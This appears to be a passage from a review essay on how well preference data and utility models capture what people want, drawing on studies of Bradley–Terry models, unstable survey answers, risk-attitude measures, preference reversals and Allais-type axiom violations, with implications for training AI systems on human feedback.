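The gap between two options' scores in a Bradley–Terry model measures how reliably a person tells them apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to her. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious typo to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice rates are the same, the model treats the two improvements as equal in size. Asking people to choose between gambles would show the difference, because hardly anyone would accept a noticeable risk of dangerous advice to get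 rid of a typo.

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so developers never observe a choice rate for that pair. Their own data consist of more than 25,000 judgments of how much annotators would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. These amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve and have thinner tails, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the model. This is a weak test and a less convincing argument than the spelling example. The model assumes logistic errors in repeated comparisons of the same pair, whereas the amounts come from thousands of different pairs, some of which really were closer than others.

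The Bradley–Terry model also restricts which patterns of choice are possible. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, each with its own choice rate, and the model has to reproduce all of these rates with 999 free numbers. It can use so few partly because it rules out cycles. If Ana usually picked A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could reproduce her choices, as Fang and colleagues explain. The version for longer lists of options also assumes that the odds between two of them never depend on what else is available. In a classic counterexample, described in the Stanford textbook, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the model predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, though she has no reason to drive less.

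### Options a person cannot rank

Sometimes a person cannot rank two options but does not find them equally good either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A small bonus shows how a gap differs from indifference. An extra $100 for staying would decide the matter for someone who found the two lives exactly equal, but probably not for someone who could not rank them.

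When a researcher makes an annotator choose between two answers she cannot compare, she picks one, and the dataset records a preference. If "preferring" something just means choosing it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the completeness axiom holds automatically as long as people have to choose. The data then satisfy the axiom because of how the researcher collected them. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude, which had no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. Other scales include a tie, but this only partly helps, because an annotator may choose "tie" when the answers are equally good or when she has no idea how to compare them.

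A gap in a person's preferences can also look like inconsistency in the data. Suppose Ana picks each country half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives life in the two countries equal scores. She always prefers life in the first country with an extra $100 to the same life without it. The model therefore implies that she will almost always pick the first country with the extra $100 over the second. If she still picks each half the time, she looks irrational, although her preferences may be consistent apart from the gap.

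Experiments suggest that incomplete preferences are common. In Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), about 40% of participants expressed incomplete preferences when they had the chance, and forcing people to decide led to more inconsistencies. Indirect signs put the share with incomplete preferences as high as 98%, but those signs could have other causes. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants could put off a decision. Most of those who did so departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, and much less by contradicting themselves. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these participants' choices better than a full ranking did. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found choice patterns that fit incomplete preferences when people did not know the odds of an event.

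Better procedures can recover some of the information about preferences that forced choice loses. In the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several joint favourites from a menu. The experimenters then drew one menu at random and let each person choose from it again. Anyone who switched to an option they had not selected received it but lost part of a cash payment, and anyone who had selected the whole menu got a random item. This gave people a reason to select all of their favourites and nothing else.

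Theorists can also drop the completeness axiom. A common approach represents Ana's preferences with a set of utility functions, and counts her as preferring A to B only if every function ranks A above B. An AI system could act where the functions agree and ask her about the rest. This works only if her preferences satisfy the other axioms, including transitivity, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) presents experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. The established theories drop either completeness or transitivity, but not both. A theory that drops both is possible, but according to *Ever since Ellsberg* nobody has yet built one in the standard framework of lotteries or tested one against data.

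### What alignment adds

An economist studying how much people value remote work can measure that alone. A powerful AI system would have to compare outcomes that differ in many ways, including outcomes that nobody has faced. If 20 yes-or-no features are enough to describe an outcome, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes. Ranking them by pairwise comparison takes more than 19 million questions, even if the answers never vary. A person answering one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 18 years without a day off.

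A respondent would also find some of the questions unintelligible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes using von Neumann's method on someone who wants peace in Syria and would also like to be able to play the piano. She has to compare peace in Syria with a lottery that brings either peace or the ability to play. To believe she really faced that choice, she would need very strange beliefs about the world, and those beliefs might affect her answer.

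Researchers therefore assume that utility has some structure. If each of the 20 features adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, 20 numbers are enough to score all million outcomes. Letting each pair of features interact takes another 190. Reward models rely on a looser assumption of the same kind when they score answers that nobody compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise utility functions but grant that this compactness makes them useful, because a bare list of comparisons gives almost no guidance in a new situation. But the score for a new outcome is only as good as the assumed structure. If remote work matters to Ana mainly because she has small children, a model that adds up features will be wrong about her in ten years, however many questions she answers today.

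A system that learns from fallible people also needs a model of their errors. Converting Ana's 75% choice rate into a utility difference required assumptions about both the shape and the size of her errors. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors favour neither option. If long answers consistently mislead annotators, the fitted model will represent their mistake as a preference for length.

When a system acts for more than one person, their utilities also need a common scale. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben ranks the three contracts as she does and is also indifferent at 70%. Their utilities are identical, but four remote days might matter a great deal to her and only slightly to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this could be true even if they agreed about every possible lottery, because each person's unit and zero point are arbitrary. So we can't tell from their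 choices who should get the better contract if only one is available. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by rescaling each annotator's payments to have the same spread. That is sensible if annotators differ only in how freely they spend imaginary money, but it also erases any real difference in how much they care.

### When a ranking is enough

Few uses of preference data need all of this.

| Use | What the data must supply |
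|---|---|
| Picking one person's favourite from a short list, with no risk | A ranking that identifies the top option |
| Choosing between gambles for one person | Utilities on an interval scale |
| Setting one policy for many different situations | Interval-scale utilities with the same unit in every situation |
| Learning from answers that vary | A model of the errors, in addition to the above |
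| Acting on outcomes that nobody has compared | A structure that extends to them |
| Acting for several people by adding up their utilities | A common scale for different people |

An app that recommends Ana's favourite restaurant needs only the first row, but an AI system needs all six if it takes risks in unfamiliar situations on behalf of millions of people and relies on their imperfect answers.

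Annotators rank a chatbot's answers to the same request, but training changes the answers to many requests at once and can improve some while making others worse. Choosing between versions of the chatbot therefore requires knowing how much better or worse each answer is, which rankings don't show. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one version corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style of two other answers, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second version wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that sees only which answer won can always find the version the developer would prefer.

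Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that even unlimited, error-free comparisons cannot guarantee a model close to the best available one. They treat training as teaching a model which of its existing strategies to use for which questions. If the model could identify the best strategy for each question separately, a ranking would be enough. It usually can't, so it has to use the same strategy for a whole group of questions, which makes the sizes of the gains and losses matter. In the worst case, the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. A similar limit holds when people's errors follow a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

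These are worst-case results. They show that for any given method, some set of utilities would defeat it, but they don't show whether real people's utilities come close to such a set. RLHF has clearly worked well for some purposes, and Zhao and colleagues expect the limitation to do less harm when developers train a model to follow instructions or behave safely. They expect more harm to reasoning, where a strategy such as rechecking earlier steps may lose most comparisons because it looks clumsy, even though it occasionally prevents a serious mistake.

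Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the size of annotators' preferences by asking them for prices, which they report took only about 6 to 10% longer per comparison. A reward learned from those prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a reward learned from simple choices. Some advantage was expected, since only the first reward was learned from prices. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is always worth the same amount of utility. Still, the prices evidently contained information about the size of annotators' preferences that the simple choices did not.

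## Repeating the measurement and changing the method

The range of 60 to 80% for Ana's indifference point was hypothetical. Researchers ask the same people the same question twice to see how much real answers change, and they measure the same preference in several ways to see how much the answers depend on the method. Psychologists call agreement between occasions test-retest reliability, and agreement between methods convergent validity.

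Poor agreement has two common explanations. People may have a settled preference that the questions measure badly, or they may have none and form one while answering, which psychologists call constructing a preference. The difference matters because repeating a measurement averages out random error, as with the bathroom scale, but cannot remove the question's own influence on the answer.

### Opinions that change between interviews

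Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so. Based on congressional voting records, he thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

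The timing of the changes was odder still. A person's 1956 answer predicted her 1960 answer as well as her 1958 answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answer should have been the poorer guide. Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, then

share taking the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

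and 13 in 20 implies that s is 0.3. This "black and white" model fitted one question almost perfectly, the one about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse put the share of people with a real opinion on it below 20%. Political scientists call the remaining answers non-attitudes.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different model can fit equally well. Suppose everyone has a real opinion but gives the opposite answer about 23% of the time, perhaps because the question is vague. About 13 in 20 people will again take the same side twice, however far apart the interviews are, and 47.5% will take the same side all three times, as in the guessing model. If the two sides are equally popular, three interviews are not enough to distinguish a public in which 70% are guessing from one in which everyone is somewhat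 unreliable. A fourth interview would help only a little, since the guessing model predicts that 39% would take the same side every time and the other model predicts 36%. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* analysed the same interviews with a model that lets a person's answers vary around a real attitude, and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had one.

Converse had better evidence from people who had brought up a subject, such as race, unprompted elsewhere in the interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty. Vague wording can't fully explain unstable answers if the same wording gets stable answers from people who care about the issue.

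Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found similar instability in interviews from January and June 1980. Only 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman doubted that the rest had no opinion, and they complained that "measurement error" was little more than a name for whatever researchers had failed to explain. In their view, most people have conflicting thoughts about most issues and answer from whichever come to mind.

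Suppose Ana can think of seven reasons to keep government services as they are and three to cut them, and she answers based on the first one that comes to mind. If she is asked twice, she will give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though she is neither ignorant nor careless and her reasons haven't changed.

On this account, an earlier question can change the answer by bringing a reason to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness, so some may have given a better answer. It is hard to say which order measures what they really wanted. A survey that leaves out the question about American reporters isn't neutral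 either, because it records the opinions of people who mostly haven't thought about reciprocity.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman produced a shift of this kind in 1981 by changing only the description of the options. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. The outcomes are identical, so at least half of these people would have answered differently if they had read the other version. This shift, which psychologists call a framing effect, is a problem for any utility function over outcomes, because such a function assigns identical outcomes the same value however they are worded.

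### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments in which people evaluated the same gambles in two ways. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The researchers asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

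Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, although anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Across the six pairs that the researchers analysed, 42.5% of responses showed this reversal. Only 3.1% showed the opposite one, in which students chose the long shot but asked more for the safe bet.

If the students had one ranking and only made random errors in reporting it, their choices would have to be close to coin tosses to produce a gap this large. Yet 65% of them never described any of their preferences as "slight", and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

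Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. Changing the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, while changing the possible winnings affected only their prices. Reversals were also less lopsided when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Selling prices for the long shots in the first experiment had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, whereas buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below.

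In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested 14 students individually, used a roulette wheel and real money, and had each student make every choice and name every price three times, with reminders of the earlier answers. Even so, 32.1% of responses were reversals of the expected kind and 4.8% were reversals of the opposite kind. One student they interviewed afterwards had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Averaging his answers would only make the contradiction clearer. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

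This complicates Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask annotators for prices, because naming a price may change what an annotator focuses on. Unlike a bet, a chatbot's answer has no jackpot for her to start from when setting a price, so the distortion might be much smaller or take a different form.

### How consistent is a taste for risk?

Gambles provide the scale for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function, so it matters whether people's attitudes to risk are stable. Psychologists and economists have measured attitudes to risk more thoroughly than almost any other preference. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures, and divided the measures into three types.

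| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described attitude | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank people identically, and 0 that one measure does not help predict the other. On a typical behavioural task, three quarters of the differences between people are random error. Some habits are much easier to measure. Reports of smoking, for example, had a reliability of 0.91. As the time between tests grows from months to decades, agreement between them falls substantially for self-reports. It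 falls less for behavioural tasks, where it starts lower.

Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. Between measures of different types, it was around 0.1 or lower. Noise alone would keep these figures down, but it is possible to work out by how much. If a self-described attitude and a behavioural task measured exactly the same trait, and differed only through random error, their expected correlation would be

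√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

The actual figure is about a quarter of that. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended more on whether both measures were of the same type and whether both concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Most of the behavioural tasks paid real money, which economists often regard as the way to get honest answers. Yet people's scores on one task barely predicted their scores on another (the average correlation was 0.08). When the researchers ranked everyone from most to least daring on each task, the rankings agreed little more than random ones would.

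Members of the team also classified the same people as risk-seeking or risk-averse on each of six of the tasks. The share classified as risk-seeking ranged from 0% in a balloon-inflating game to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of people received the same classification on all six tasks, compared with the 9% that shuffling the results at random would have produced. An AI system that used the balloon game to learn how much risk to take on someone's behalf would be far more cautious than one that used the card game.

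The self-reports were more consistent. Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single underlying score that helps account for many measures, as general intelligence does for mental tests. It appeared in people's stated attitudes and in their reports of activities such as smoking, but barely in the tasks. Among the 109 people who repeated everything six months later, the general factor had a test-retest correlation of 0.85, compared with an average of 0.46 for the tasks.

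Frey and colleagues think stable self-reports reflect more than people's stable picture of themselves as daring or cautious. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who knew the person, while laboratory tasks correlated at about 0.1. That makes pure self-deception unlikely, though friends may also have heard the person describe herself. Even so, a general willingness to take risks is much less specific than a utility function. It may predict that Ana is bolder than Ben, but not the odds at which she would accept a particular gamble.

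### Who should get the kidney?

Moral preferences might be steadier than a taste for gambling, since people take them more seriously. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, tested this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Boerstler and colleagues had studied the stability of such judgments in 2024, but with fewer than 50 participants per group. Keswani and colleagues analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

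Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients on different sides of the screen so that people would not recognise them. On average, people departed from their most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will contradict herself in 32% of pairs of answers.

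People repeated their answers most often when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less often when the facts were evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues take this link between difficulty and changed answers as a sign that the changes are not just random noise. However, simple noise would produce the same pattern. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors of a constant size rarely change an easy choice and often change a close one.

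Their data on change over time are more informative. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two models of the same person would make the same decision. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart. The correlation between agreement and the gap was weak (−0.12), but purely random errors should not depend on the gap. Among the least stable people, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later answers.

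Another result is less convincing. The least stable people appeared to keep changing how much importance they gave each fact, but the researchers measured this by adding up the changes from session to session, and a running total of changes can never go down.

The instability made people harder to model. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but this model predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a person answers the same question differently when it is repeated, no model can reliably predict which answer she will give.

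Even real change is hard to interpret. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. A developer should use their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers if they were tired and had taken a shortcut. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

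### Choosing between whole lives

The studies so far covered narrow questions. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) was more ambitious and asked Americans to choose between stories of complete lives. Economists usually estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, which assumes that people can judge tiny risks of death. As Luttmer (2024) explains in *Living Large or Long*, the life stories don't need this assumption because each one gives the person's age at death.

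The researchers wrote 28 life stories. One follows Mia, a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied the details at random. Each main character died between the ages of 60 and 90 and earned up to a third more or less than was typical for the job. Some stories included a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. Respondents read two stories at a time and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

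Abdel Haq and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair of stories. They also set traps for automated respondents, including an invisible question that could be read in the page's code. They weighted the remaining 2,907 people to match the adult population. Four weeks after the first survey, they ran a second one in which each returning respondent saw one of their earlier pairs again.

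People picked the same life 74% of the time, which corresponds to a test-retest correlation of 0.49. The researchers assumed that people sometimes follow their true preference and otherwise choose at random. If n is the chance of a random answer, both answers reflect the true preference with probability (1 − n)². Setting this equal to 0.49 gives n = 0.30, so people behaved as if about 30% of their answers were random.

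The survey is still useful with this much noise. Random answers weaken the apparent effects of income and longevity in the same proportion, so the rate at which people trade one for the other stays the same. With almost 30,000 choices, the researchers could detect that people cared about income, longevity and hardship at work, but they could not detect any effect of the sentence about good health. Presumably this is because one remark is easy to miss in a story several paragraphs long, not because Americans are indifferent to their health.

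However, the 30% figure measures only inconsistency. The repeated pair contained the same stories in the same words. If the cowboy boots made Mia's life sound more charming than it would be to live, they probably did so both times, and the model would count their influence as part of the true preference. The order of the two stories did affect people's choices, which is one sign that presentation mattered. The researchers assumed that each person has stable preferences over lives, so the 30% figure can't be evidence for that assumption.

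### Separating noise from construction

To tell a badly measured preference from a constructed one, researchers need to average out the noise in each method and then see whether the methods agree, not just repeat a question.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, did this for the safe bets and long shots. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money. If someone nearly always takes the bet over $4, nearly always takes $6 over the bet, and chooses each about half the time at $5, she values the bet at about $5, even though she never names a price. When the researchers worked out values this way, most of the reversals disappeared, and the few that remained were small. But when they asked the same people to name prices directly, the reversals were common again.

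So these people did have a fairly consistent ranking even though their choices were noisy, which counts against the idea that they were making everything up on the spot. But noise in their choices can't explain their prices, which were too high for all the bets, especially the long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people were regular within each kind of task and concluded that choosing and pricing involve very different mental processes. An assistant that learned only from Ana's prices could predict them extremely accurately and still pick the wrong bet for her.

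Frey and colleagues' data allow a similar test for risk. If lottery tasks were merely noisy measures of a lasting trait, combining several should cancel some of the noise and make the result more stable over six months. The combined lottery score was not much more stable than the scores on separate tasks, whereas the general factor in the self-reports passed the same test easily. What the lotteries had in common may have been partly a passing state, such as how people happened to approach lotteries that day.

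Disagreement between methods doesn't always mean that people constructed their answers, because the methods may measure different things. Bagaïni and colleagues note that risky driving depends on having a car, heavy drinking may reflect addiction, and lottery choices depend partly on skill with numbers. A person can be reckless on skis and careful with her savings without being inconsistent. Experiments that keep the options the same and change only the procedure, as with the two descriptions of the disease or the choices and prices for the same bets, give stronger evidence that people construct their answers.

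Neither explanation fits every preference. People's answers are most stable on their own habits, their political party, issues they already care about, and questions where nearly every consideration favors the same answer. They are least stable on remote policies and difficult trade-offs, where people have had little reason to settle on a view. Many of the questions a powerful AI system would need answered are unfamiliar in this way, because they concern outcomes nobody has lived through.

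## Whether people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes

When people's choices violate an axiom, a researcher can show them the conflict and ask whether they made a mistake. If they say they did, their inconsistent choices may reflect a consistent preference that is worth trying to recover. But if they understand the axiom and still stand by both choices, a utility function misdescribes what they want, and an assistant that changed their choices to fit one would be overruling them.

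### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous test case in the early 1950s. Suppose Ana chooses a gamble and then draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and her prize depends on both. She chooses once between gambles A and B, and once between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
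| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because they will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function over these prizes allows both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of x. Then

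A over B requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x > 0.909

D over C requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x < 0.909

Picking A and D violates the independence axiom, under which a part that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. That leaves tickets 1 to 11, where Ana faces the same choice both times, between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Someone who picks A and D takes the certain $1 million the first time and the gamble the second.

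The statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of the axiom, at first made the popular choices. After laying the gambles out by ticket, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the popular choices were not an error. If Ana picks B and draws ticket 1, she has given up a certain million, which may feel much worse than drawing ticket 1 after picking D.

A defender of utility functions can reply that getting nothing after giving up a sure million is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing, and should have its own utility. Ana's choices then no longer violate the axiom, but researchers would have to measure the utility of each outcome separately for everything she might have had instead. And if they may redescribe the outcomes after seeing her choices, they can make any choices fit.

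### Asking people which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment modelled on Savage's change of mind with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first said which rules they wanted to follow when choosing between lotteries, which were shown as coloured circles and could pay from $0 to $30. The transitivity rule was roughly that if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for them. Participants who turned the rule down would make that last choice themselves. Their decision about the rule could affect how much real money they received.

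Participants also saw the opposite of each rule (for example, if you choose A over B and B over C, the computer will choose C over A) and some meaningless filler rules. About 85% wanted the computer to apply a standard rule and 11% wanted it to apply an opposite one, so they weren't simply agreeing to whatever appeared on the screen.

Everyone then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tended to provoke violations. People who had asked for a rule did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not asked for it, a difference that could be due to chance.

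Finally, the computer showed each person every case in which she had broken a rule she wanted to follow. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Across 468 cases, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and changed nothing 37% of the time.

| Rule | Wanted it | Wanted its opposite | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
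|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is the favourite among A, B and C, choose A over B | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both makes no difference | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
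| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The 47% average depends on how many questions the researchers asked about each rule. Dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 cases, and weighting all six rules equally would raise the average to 57%. The differences between rules are more informative. When people had answered the same question in two different ways, they usually repaired the inconsistency. They repaired only a third of independence violations, and in nearly half of all independence violations they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

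When someone wants a rule, sees that she has broken it and changes nothing, her choice is hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many people were tired. In a version of their study where people had to pay $1 to turn a rule down, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last ones. Some people may also not have understood the explanation, since the three rules with the lowest repair rates all involve mixing lotteries.

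A larger online experiment with 500 people focused on independence, and its results cast doubt on the view that breaking this axiom is a mistake. Three quarters of participants wanted the rule and a quarter wanted its opposite. When people saw that their choices violated the rule they had asked for, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. They may just have been matching their choices to whatever they had ticked earlier.

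People who scored below average on a test of reflective reasoning favoured the independence axiom when they revised. They changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and dropped it 17% of the time, while people who scored above average did each about equally often. If revision shows what people think after careful reflection, one would expect the more reflective people to favour the axiom at least as strongly as the less reflective.

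### Running it again

By 2026, researchers were widely citing the experiment as evidence that violations are mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the original tests had treated every lottery choice as independent evidence, even though one person could make many of them. They instead gave each person one score per rule and compared the repair rate for each rule with the rate for its opposite. The difference was clear for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

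For some of the other four rules, the lack of a difference is weaker evidence than it seems. People repaired 79% of their violations of consistency, more than for any other rule. But so few people had asked for the opposite rule that the comparison rests on seven violations, which could miss even a large difference. The null result for independence is stronger evidence because the experiment with 500 people also found no difference.

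Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online, fixing the analysis in advance. People again repaired violations of the rule more often than violations of its opposite, but the rates were only 21% and 7%, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data scored the same way. The new participants may not have been reading closely, since 51% asked for the opposite rule, while 12% did in the laboratory. Still, they left most violations of the rule unrepaired, even though it was one of the two that did best in the reanalysis.

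Bayle and colleagues suggest that people struggle to see how the rules about mixtures apply to their own choices. They also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't see that a choice breaks a rule isn't rejecting the rule by making that choice.

Better evidence that people reject the independence axiom comes from experiments in which they read arguments about their particular choices instead of an abstract rule. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people kept violating the axiom after reading the case for it, though the study had only 29 participants and no real stakes. Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse have since found the same in two much larger studies, published in 2024 and 2025. People therefore support independence much less when they can see why someone might want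 to violate it.

### A reason to break the rule

This points to a weakness in Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, which *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) had identified in an early version of the study. A simple rule looks attractive in the abstract, and nothing on the screen reminded people of reasons to break it, such as the regret that Allais had in mind. Including the opposite rules doesn't help, because nobody has a good reason to want them. People may also have felt that a researcher who points out an inconsistency expects them to remove it.

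Nielsen and Rehbeck had tried to prevent this by having the computer remind people of a rule they had picked themselves and by making no option the default. They also point out that few people changed their minds in Slovic and Tversky's study, even after an explicit explanation, which suggests that such pressure is weak.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to give the reasons for breaking a rule a fair hearing. They left out the opposite rules and called the standard ones "choice assistants". Everyone reviewed all her choices about a rule together, whether or not she had broken it. The lotteries appeared in a form that let people see what each would pay on the same draw:

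| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%. The dominance rule therefore requires choosing Lottery 1. However, anyone who chooses it has a 20% chance of winning nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that outcome could knowingly choose Lottery 2.

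Among the 237 people in the main experiment, support for the rules was lower than in Ohio. It ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that the Allais choices break directly. (The shared part is $1 million in one pair of gambles and nothing in the other.)

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. The intentional share was 91% for branch independence, 73% for transitivity and 45% for dominance.

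The study's summary that 52% of people intentionally break at least one rule covers only the participants who could be classified. More than half of all participants gave mixed answers that fit no category. Of the 237 participants, 55 clearly stood by their violations and 26 clearly disowned them.

Their definition also makes it easy for a choice to count as intentional. Someone who declines the assistant because she likes to choose for herself, then leaves her answers alone because she wants to go home, counts as having deliberately rejected the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because they asked for revisions only from people who had already accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in that way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. It was 62.5% among people who had wanted branch independence and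 13% among those who had wanted dominance. A good part of the disagreement between the two teams therefore comes from whom they counted.

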